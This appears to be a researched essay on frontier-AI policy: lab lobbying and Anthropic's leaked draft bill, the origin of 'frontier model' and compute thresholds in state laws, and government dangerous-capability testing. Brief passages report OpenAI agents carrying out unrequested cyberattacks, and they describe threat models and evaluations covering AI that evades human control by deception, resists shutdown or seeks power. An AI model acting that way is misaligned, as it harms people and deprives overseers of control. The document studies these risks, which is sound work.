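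The results also provide little evidence about frontier labs. The business category contains 709 comments from firms of many kinds. A lab's safety framework or blog post would probably count as a website, and the researchers do not know what the cited websites contain. They also have less complete data on authors' affiliations for websites than for research papers, so they may have missed many cases of companies citing themselves.

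The study also does not measure what effect the evidence had, because many of the dockets have not led to a rule. Tran and colleagues review other work, which has mixed findings on whether comments influence rules. Susan Webb Yackee and co-authors found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment to protect a rule in court, so agency citations are also a poor measure of influence.

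### Proposals outside the docket

Consultation comments are public. When companies lobby, federal law requires them to report what they spend and which issues and bills they lobby on, but not to attach the papers they hand over. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. The increases show that both labs were quickly building a presence in Washington, but not what they asked for.

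Governments also share information with companies privately, and a company that sees a plan early can suggest changes while they are still easy to make. In 2026 the White House shared the outline of its voluntary AI security framework with a handful of technology companies before releasing the details to anyone else. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that more than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and right called on the administration to publish the details.

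Bill text is also hard to study because the public seldom sees the drafts that many interested groups send to congressional staff. One of Anthropic's drafts leaked in October 2026, so researchers can compare the lab's published policy with the law it was proposing in private.

### From Anthropic's framework to a draft bill

In June, Anthropic (2026) published the *Advanced AI Framework*, which set out what the company thought governments should soon do about the most serious risks. Anthropic's safety roadmap had included "a roadmap for policymakers" as a goal, and the company recorded in July that the framework met that goal.

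Anthropic's proposals would apply to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a risk report every six months, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Independent evaluators would review the risk reports. Anthropic was asking the law to require much of what it already did, as its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provided for risk reports and external review of them.

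Anthropic was less definite about how a government should stop a dangerous model and offered several options. An agency could act if a company had not published the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency might impose remedies itself or have to seek them in court. In an emergency, it might be allowed to issue an order that took effect at once but lapsed if a court did not uphold it.

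In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. He also wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, followed by an attempt at global coordination.

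The draft bill is dated 29 September. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes 37 pages marked privileged and confidential, with an empty findings section, three possible titles and blanks for some of the penalties. The text never mentions Anthropic, and Rijo could not confirm who wrote it. But Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, had already acknowledged the draft after Politico published it on 16 October. In a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called it a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. He said that federal policymakers had wanted to know how those ideas would look as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices.

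The translation kept the framework's compute threshold and roughly its timetable, but changed some of the terms that matter most.

| | *Advanced AI Framework*, June 2026 | Draft bill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁵ training operations | More than 10²⁵ training operations |
| Outside evaluation | Regular, with risk reports at least every six months | Every 180 days |
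| Who may evaluate | Published standards, and possibly licences and official ratings | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who pays evaluators | Government or a pooled industry fund, to keep them independent of any one lab | The lab may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing reports, inadequate evaluation or a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm |
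| State law | Congress should override it only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation |

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that a model could be blocked only if it posed a danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The figures match California's definition of catastrophic risk. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model. According to Rijo, the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

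Some of this was already in the framework, where Anthropic had listed court enforcement as a safeguard against government overreach. The framework also did not forbid labs to pay their evaluators, though it warned that companies might shop around for lenient ones and suggested assigning highly rated evaluators at random. The bill used the options easiest on developers. Under the framework, a government could have stopped a company from releasing further models for not having them properly evaluated, whereas the bill would have required it to show that disaster was close.

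### Criticism and Anthropic's reply

People who normally support strict AI laws reacted harshly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. The court would not defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

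Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators without licences to compete by offering the least demanding audit at the lowest price. Anthropic had given a similar warning in June. Hashim also complained that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With state safety laws overridden, only Congress could make the rules stricter, and it might well act too late in such a fast-moving field. Hashim did think the draft's rules on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research were better than those in the leading bill in Congress.

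Cimino defended the general design. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse without setting the bar so high that nobody uses it. He compared the procedure to emergency action on workplace safety. He said the harm threshold came directly from California law and would not protect companies from liability. He also thought some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left the states free to regulate as they liked. Amodei's ideas on pacing were missing because the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy.

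Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with workplace safety. A mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so he wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He noted that even US workplace law lets a court issue a temporary order without notifying the employer beforehand. He also saw little reason to rely on an evaluator chosen by the lab when that evaluator might be the government's only source of information inside the company.

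Critics linked the draft to Anthropic's disputes with the government. On 12 June, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models. The administration had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that a judge paused the designation. Hashim thought the bill was clearly the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious executive branch. This is plausible, since the draft barred every other agency and official from suspending a model. But Cimino wrote that it left export controls and other national security powers in place, in which case it might not have prevented the June order. A company can fear arbitrary power for good reasons as well as selfish ones, and the text alone doesn't show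 which shaped this bill.

Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state law. Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He said only that it was probably time to look at the harm threshold again. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a set of principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of them: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The last three go well beyond the leaked bill.

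The leak therefore affected what Anthropic asked for, or at least what it said it would ask for. Without the leak, congressional offices would have had the September text while outsiders had the June framework, so few people could have seen the difference.

### Competing bills and a split between labs

AI labs sometimes take opposing positions when they lobby. Massachusetts senators have considered requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI over the requirement. Four months is shorter than the interval Anthropic proposed in either its framework or its draft bill. The draft bill would also have overridden state rules of this kind, so the promised revision on evaluators is more than a technical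 change.

In Congress, the main rival to Anthropic's draft began as a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the 269-page document would have placed a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI. It also included mandatory outside audits, whistleblower protections and civil penalties (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, *US Federal*, 2026). The sponsors published it on 4 June to collect comments before introducing a bill (Roll Call, 2026), and they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Anyone could read the discussion draft and object to it, while Anthropic's went only to selected offices.

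A lab did influence the Obernolte–Trahan bill, but by giving a legislator a reason to support it rather than text to copy. LawAI recounts that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept limits on state laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had moved her to support the bill.

By 4 December 2026 Congress had three major proposals before it, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike both the June discussion draft and Anthropic's text, they would not override stronger state laws.

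Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Anthropic's draft puts the burden on the government instead, since a model stays available unless the Commerce Department wins in court.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models cause to third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. The evaluators and the limits resemble proposals Amodei made in September, although he wanted the evaluators to come from independent organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The timing is consistent with the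 bill's drafters having borrowed from him, but they may equally have been responding to the same events, including an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

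## How "frontier model" became a legal category

Hardly anyone used "frontier", the word behind the name of Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act, for a regulated class of AI before 2023. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all written "frontier model" into law. Dated documents record most of the steps in between, so it is fairly easy to see which drafters reused earlier wording.

### Whether OpenAI coined the term

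In October 2023, as Britain prepared for the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who was due to take part, complained online that the government had let the AI industry set the agenda. He added that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for a source. The exchange prompted *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on the blog Making Science Public that searched a news database for early uses of the term.

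The phrase "frontier AI" appeared in 2018, and OpenAI did not coin it. On 12 March *China Daily* reported a Chinese minister's plan to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues", and on 9 April *CIO Magazine* credited China with leading "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The first academic articles that a blogger found using the phrase, from 2019, came from Chinese researchers and dealt with medicine and finance.

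But in the 2018 examples, "frontier" is an ordinary adjective meaning "advanced". English speakers had used it that way about technology since at least 1955, when an American periodical applied it to guided missiles. None of the early examples refers to a class of models that might need its own rules. That meaning emerged in 2023, and OpenAI's staff did help create it.

### A definition by danger

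*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 6 July 2023) proposed that governments regulate a narrow class of AI models. It built on the term "foundation model", which came from Stanford and means a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. It defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such abilities were helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control.

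The paper has 24 authors. Eight listed an AI company as an affiliation: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere's research arm. The rest came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. OpenAI's part was larger than this count suggests. The paper credits only three people with a significant contribution that included writing and research, and two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI. The third, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. OpenAI also posted the paper on its website. Being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim and did not commit anyone's employer.

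Ó hÉigeartaigh called this the first proper definition he could find, but Anderljung and colleagues quote an earlier one in a footnote. It covers models that come close to or exceed the average capability of the best existing models, and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Stilgoe was wrong about who invented the phrase but broadly right about the circle it came from. By mid-2023, researchers inside the labs and those who worked with them were using the phrase as a technical term.

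They warned that rules based on private-sector expertise, including their own, could be biased towards industry, and asked governments to seek detailed advice from academics and civil society before adopting any of the proposals.

The definition is based on what a model *could* do, because many of the checks in the paper would have to happen before anyone knew what the model can do. It excludes narrow systems, even lethal ones such as a program built only to find toxic molecules, which the paper leaves to more targeted laws. Someone applying the definition has to judge what a general model might turn out to be capable of, and the paper concedes that the definition is too imprecise for a regulation.

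### A definition by comparison

Twenty days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and best practice. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), drops danger from the definition. It defines frontier models as large machine-learning models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and "can perform a wide variety of tasks". Because this definition depends only on capability, it could include a harmless model and would exclude a dangerous one that its rivals had overtaken.

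Read literally, the definition covers few models for long, because a model that outperforms every existing model becomes an existing model when it is released. The Frontier Model Forum now uses a looser test for membership. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that companies have deployed widely for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities. The Forum deliberately made this definition wider than the current state of the art to admit more organisations.

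*Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) suggested that the Frontier Model Forum might be the first true AI lobby. The Forum, which is funded by its members' fees, states that it does not lobby. But one of its founding aims was to share knowledge with policymakers, so it can spread a definition without lobbying.

British officials used both kinds of definition within two months. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers later told UK Parliament would help the country adopt safe AI. On 7 September it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) attributed the change to the risks of more capable systems, such as threats to cybersecurity and biosecurity. The new name suited a team that now mainly evaluated danger. In November the team became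 Britain's AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

UKTN (2023) reported the official definition that came with the new name: highly capable foundation models with dangerous capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Making Science Public noted that this wording matches a GovAI post of 10 July, in which Anderljung and two co-authors introduced their paper. About eight weeks after the post, the British government was describing its own team with a think tank's summary of a paper written partly at OpenAI.

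For the summit itself, officials switched to defining frontier AI by comparison with existing models. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) described it as highly capable general-purpose models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" and match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. Officials wrote that they had built on definitions from civil society and companies, and their wording is plainly close to the Forum's. The main change was from "exceed" to "match or exceed", which added the leading models already on sale to the definition. Danger still shaped the summit's scope, because its hosts chose to focus on misuse and loss of control and included some narrow systems with hazardous abilities.

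### Why lawmakers turned to arithmetic

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, regulated "dual-use foundation models" and avoided the word "frontier". It contained two definitions, which *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* sets out in full. The first covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the learned numbers inside a model) that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health.

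The order gave three examples of dangers: making it easier for non-experts to create or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Anderljung and colleagues had listed the same three in July, with "and" instead of "or" in the quoted phrase. The order omitted their fourth example, disinformation. The match is too close to be a coincidence, although the phrase in both texts may come from a third.

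The order's second definition was the provisional 10²⁶ threshold, lowered to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. The July paper also mentions 10²⁶ in an appendix as an example of a simple threshold and estimates that this much computation would cost roughly $100 million or more, but it does not recommend any definition. The order's drafters may have taken the number from there, or they could have reached it independently, since it is a round figure somewhat above the largest training runs of the time.

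The appeal of a compute threshold is easier to see beside the alternatives.

| | Danger | Relative capability | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by | July 2023 paper; first definition in the US order | Frontier Model Forum; Bletchley summit | Second definition in the US order; California's SB 53 |
| Includes | General models that might cause severe harm | The best general models of the moment | Models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation |
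| Leaves out | Harmless leaders and dangerous narrow systems | Dangerous models that rivals have overtaken | Capable models trained cheaply |
| When a developer can tell | After testing, and perhaps not even then | After comparison with rivals' models | Before training begins |

The last row mattered most because, if a law applies during development, a company has to know whether it is covered before anyone can test the model. Developers plan their computation carefully beforehand because it is expensive. LawAI's paper adds that regulators can measure and verify the amount of computation, and that companies find it harder to manipulate than most alternatives. The expense also means that a company above the threshold can usually afford to comply.

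A law that applied only to models with known dangerous properties would also let a company avoid regulation by not looking for those properties, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Anderljung and colleagues considered regulating only models likely to outperform the best model already shown to be safe. But a better algorithm or dataset can make a model stronger than its size suggests, and a regulator would need sensitive information to detect this.

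### Working out which side of the line a model falls on

Developers can estimate training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in the training text. The factor is 6 because each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects it.

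Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

The result is 3.6 times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, but only 36 per cent of California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The same model would need to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds both thresholds.

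The formula covers the initial training run, but developers usually train a model further before releasing it. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) towards the total. Because the original run counts too, the law could have covered a small company that lightly adapts someone else's enormous model. The bill avoids this by limiting the term "frontier developer" to a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computation.

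### How revenue narrows the group

California's present test followed a failed bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill regulated "covered models", which the version passed by the state senate that May defined as any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any other model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. The second part would have caught powerful models that took less computation to train. LawAI's paper explains that this guarded against the law covering too little as algorithms improved. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the state assembly replaced the second part with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which the paper describes as a guard against the law covering too much as computation became cheaper.

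SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold, named the category "frontier model" and moved the financial test from the model to the company. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, while smaller ones have lighter duties.

Suppose three companies each train the trillion-parameter model above. A start-up with $60 million in revenue is a frontier developer but not a large one. A similar start-up that belongs to a group with $2 billion in revenue is a large frontier developer, because its affiliates' revenue counts. A retailer with $5 billion in sales is also a large frontier developer, even if it earns nothing from AI. But if the retailer trains only the 400-billion-parameter model, it is not a frontier developer under California's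 definition, whatever its revenue.

A revenue test would not count a lab as large if it had billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet to sell. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested a spending test instead, and their sample clause covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would cover developers with either high AI revenue or high spending.

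New York first adopted its own test, then moved to California's. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computation to train. It also covered models distilled from one of these, meaning trained on the larger model's output to achieve similar abilities, if the computation cost more than $5 million. A developer counted as large if it had spent over $100 million on computation in total.

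The legislature then repealed and replaced that text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the new revenue threshold is the same as SB 53's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the new definition of a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with no mention of distillation. The law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models.

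| Law | Term | Which models | Which developers have the fullest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the European Commission can designate others | No revenue test |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model | Foundation models above 10²⁶ operations, counting later training | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
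| New York RAISE Act, original | Frontier model | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million in total computing costs |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Frontier model | Foundation models above 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier model | Foundation models above 10²⁶ operations, counting later training | Over $500 million in annual revenue |

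### States copying states

The three state laws share wording as well as a number. California's SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists almost the same three conditions for New York. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also defines an affiliate in exactly the same words as California's law.

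Illinois followed California most closely. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage repeats California's definitions of "foundation model" and "frontier model" with only trivial changes. One of the few differences is in the definition of "deploy", which in California excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. Illinois adds research to those exclusions. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls the California law a model for the Illinois one. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes all three laws as very similar in scope, apart from an audit requirement in Illinois.

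The companies' influence on the wording in New York and Illinois was probably mostly indirect. Legislators there could copy a finished statute, and had good reason to, since the same few developers would have to comply in every state. California also had public sources to draw on. SB 53's findings cite the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models and the governor's report on frontier AI policy, so "frontier" was already in official use in the state.

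European legislators used a different term, "general-purpose AI", for much the same companies. They were already using it when "Frontier AI Regulation" was published in July 2023. "Frontier AI Regulation" avoided the term to keep readers from confusing its narrower category with the European one. The EU law then created a narrower category of its own by adding "with systemic risk" to "general-purpose AI".

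The European test is also more flexible. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations after considering seven criteria, which include the size and quality of its training data, its benchmark results and its number of users. A widely used model could qualify partly because its failure would affect so many people, a factor that none of the definitions of "frontier" includes. Biden's order also borrowed from the frontier debate without using the label. Legislators in the American states chose the industry's word, though they could have called the category something else.

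### Objections to the word

Stilgoe's main complaint was that the risks on the Bletchley agenda were mostly imaginary. He thought the government should instead discuss people's actual hopes and fears about AI. The day before the summit, he joined a fringe event on topics such as policing, workers' rights, education, privacy and the climate. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at Sheffield, similarly argued that AI used in policing and job interviews was already inaccurate and prejudiced, and that looking for risks that might never exist distracted people from these problems.

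Cyberattacks, at least, are harder to call "imaginary" now that OpenAI has rated one of its own models Critical for its hacking ability. The complaint about attention is stronger. Officials answered in 2023 that existing domestic and international processes were the best place to deal with bias, misinformation and lost jobs. That division of labour is reasonable only if those processes produce results, because a law whose scope begins at 10²⁶ operations does not help someone rejected by a small, biased hiring program.

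Gina Helfrich urged people to reject the term in *The harms of terminology* (2024). Making Science Public traces the positive sound of "frontier" to an American mythology that runs from the conquest of the "Wild West" to *Star Trek*. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 post on a forum for effective altruists, mentions a colleague who connected the word with colonialism. The post also says that "frontier" is well received in Washington, where Democrats remember President Kennedy's "New Frontier" fondly, and that people who use the term may seem more sympathetic to industry because companies have settled on it. Unlike "frontier", which flatters the company that built the model, "systemic risk" gives the reason the model needs extra rules.

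Defenders of the category reply that keeping it narrow spares small firms. Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting every model below 10²⁶ operations so that academics and small developers could be sure the rules did not apply to them. California's legislators wrote the same aim into SB 53, but added that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and need another law. This is a good reason to keep the scope narrow, but it would apply equally if the law used a name other than "frontier model".

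The industry was divided over SB 53, even though the bill used its preferred word, "frontier." An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three more business associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

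### Objections to the number

A fixed compute threshold can miss dangerous models that take little computation to train, and it can cover ordinary models as large training runs become common.

Ball and Ramakrishnan use OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024 just as SB 1047 failed, to make the first case. People had expected the next major advance to come from a much larger training run. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before it answered, and the model did better the longer it spent on a question. A test based on training compute doesn't count the computation a model does while answering. The smaller o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below 10²⁶ operations, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. New York's original clause on distilled models might have covered some small models of this kind.

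They also doubt that anyone can count the operations consistently. Developers often train on text generated by another model, and training runs sometimes fail and restart from an earlier point. It is unclear whether the operations used to generate the text or lost in failed runs should count. Their paper estimates that training after the initial run takes 10 to 20 per cent of the total. If a developer spends 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations on the initial run, the total is therefore between about 9.4 × 10²⁵ and 10.6 × 10²⁵, so the later training alone can determine whether the law applies. SB 53 counts this later training but does not mention generated data or failed runs. States could adopt different counting rules, and companies near the threshold have a reason to choose whichever method gives the lower figure.

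The second case is based on how many models will pass the compute threshold. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, named seven models as the frontier in May 2026. At least 30 models had passed the European threshold by June 2025, but only a handful had passed the American one. The memo cites forecasts by Epoch AI, a research group, that 239 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2030. Most of these would legally count as frontier models despite being well behind the frontier. The revenue test would limit the damage because it applies the fullest duties only to large companies, however many models exist.

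A legislature would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve if it wanted to keep covering models as dangerous as today's, but raise it if it wanted to cover only the handful of leading models. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a formula could lower the threshold automatically, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. Sexton would avoid relying on a single number by letting federal officials adjust the threshold and designate models by their capabilities, as the EU can.

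The European Commission can amend its own threshold, but California's legislature would have to pass a new law to change the state's. California's Department of Technology can only advise, and by 1 January 2027, and every year after, it must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether developers could tell in advance that the law covered them and whether outsiders could check this.

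## How dangerous capability evaluations became a government test

Training compute doesn't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so finding out requires testing the model. In early 2023 there was little such testing, and the labs and a few outsiders they had invited did most of it. Government institutes in Britain and the United States now test models before release, using methods that draw substantially on a paper whose authors mostly worked at labs.

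### The paper that set out the method

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) asked developers to look for abilities that could cause tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Of the 21 authors, ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The others came from universities and nonprofits, and included Yoshua Bengio and Alignment Research Center co-founder Paul Christiano. Co-authors Markus Anderljung and Jade Leung also helped write "Frontier AI Regulation", which took its footnote definition of "frontier" from this paper.

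Researchers already tested models for bias, truthfulness and offensive language. Shevlane and colleagues wanted to add tests for extreme harm because training tends to produce abilities that developers did not intend or predict. They distinguished dangerous capability evaluations, which measure what a model *can* do, such as write working attack code, from alignment evaluations, which measure what it *tends* to do, such as resist being shut down, seek power or pursue goals that nobody gave it.

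"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it was misaligned. Under this rule, a developer can't excuse a dangerous ability by pointing out that the model seems well behaved. Before releasing the model, the developer needs strong controls against misuse and strong evidence from alignment evaluations that the model will behave as intended.

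The authors expected the second kind of evidence to be harder to get. A model's statement that it doesn't mind being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. Testers would have to check its behaviour across a very wide range of situations, and eventually examine its internal workings too.

The paper set aside structural risks, because they depend on forces outside the model, and harm from incompetence, because existing tests of accuracy covered it. Google DeepMind's 2025 research agenda left out much the same two areas. The paper also advised governments to track dangerous capabilities, pay for outside testing, require external audits of highly capable models and write the tests into regulation. It said labs should "educate policymakers" and take part in setting standards.

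### From a threat to a decision

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, shows how such a test works. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

The testers start with a threat, in this case an attacker who uses the model to break into computers through flaws in widely used software. They cannot responsibly let a model attack real companies, so they need a task that resembles part of an attack but is safe to run.

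One such task comes from CyberGym, a set of 1,507 real flaws in open-source software that maintainers have already repaired. The model receives the unrepaired code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. Software then runs the unrepaired and repaired versions of the program on that input. The model succeeds if only the unrepaired version crashes.

The score is the share of flaws the model reproduces when given one try at each. Mythos Preview scored 0.83, or about 1,250 flaws, compared with 0.67 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

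The last step is a decision about release, which no formula can derive from the score. CyberGym gives the model a description that a real attacker might not have, and crashing a program falls far short of breaking into a system. Anthropic therefore had the model search real software for unknown flaws as well, and it found many. Instead of releasing the model generally, the company gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction.

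Some abilities are harder to turn into a task. In 2023, Google DeepMind was developing a game called "Make-me-say" to test manipulation, in which the model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. The game is easy to score, but it is much less clear what a high score would imply about manipulation in a setting such as an election.

### How the tests moved into government

When Ian Hogarth became chair of Britain's taskforce on AI in June 2023, its department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. By September the team had more than 50 years of such experience combined. The Frontier AI Taskforce said a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or companies would be "marking their own homework".

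Most of the people who knew how to run these evaluations came from the labs or had worked with them. The taskforce's researchers included people from DeepMind, Microsoft and safety nonprofits. ARC Evals, the testing arm of Christiano's organisation, became a partner after testing models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the cybersecurity work at Trail of Bits, another partner, had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's programming model.

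"Model evaluation for extreme risks" had 21 authors, four of whom also took part in the British taskforce. Bengio and Christiano joined its advisory board, and Divya Siddarth came on secondment to help build tests of AI's social effects. Leung left OpenAI for the taskforce in October 2023 and became its Chief Technology Officer the following spring, by which time it had become the AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became a research director (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*).

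Government learned the method largely by hiring people who had helped invent it, which is more direct than a consultation and probably more effective. The new officials brought with them a view of which dangers were worth testing for. That doesn't mean they did what their old employers wanted, and several had left well-paid jobs to check those employers' work.

The institute also needed models to test. At the Bletchley summit, companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation" of their next models, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Some participants suggested going further by putting such promises into law, testing models early in training, or presuming in some cases that a model was dangerous until proved safe. The summit left these ideas for later meetings. By February 2024 the institute was testing unreleased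 models under the voluntary arrangement.

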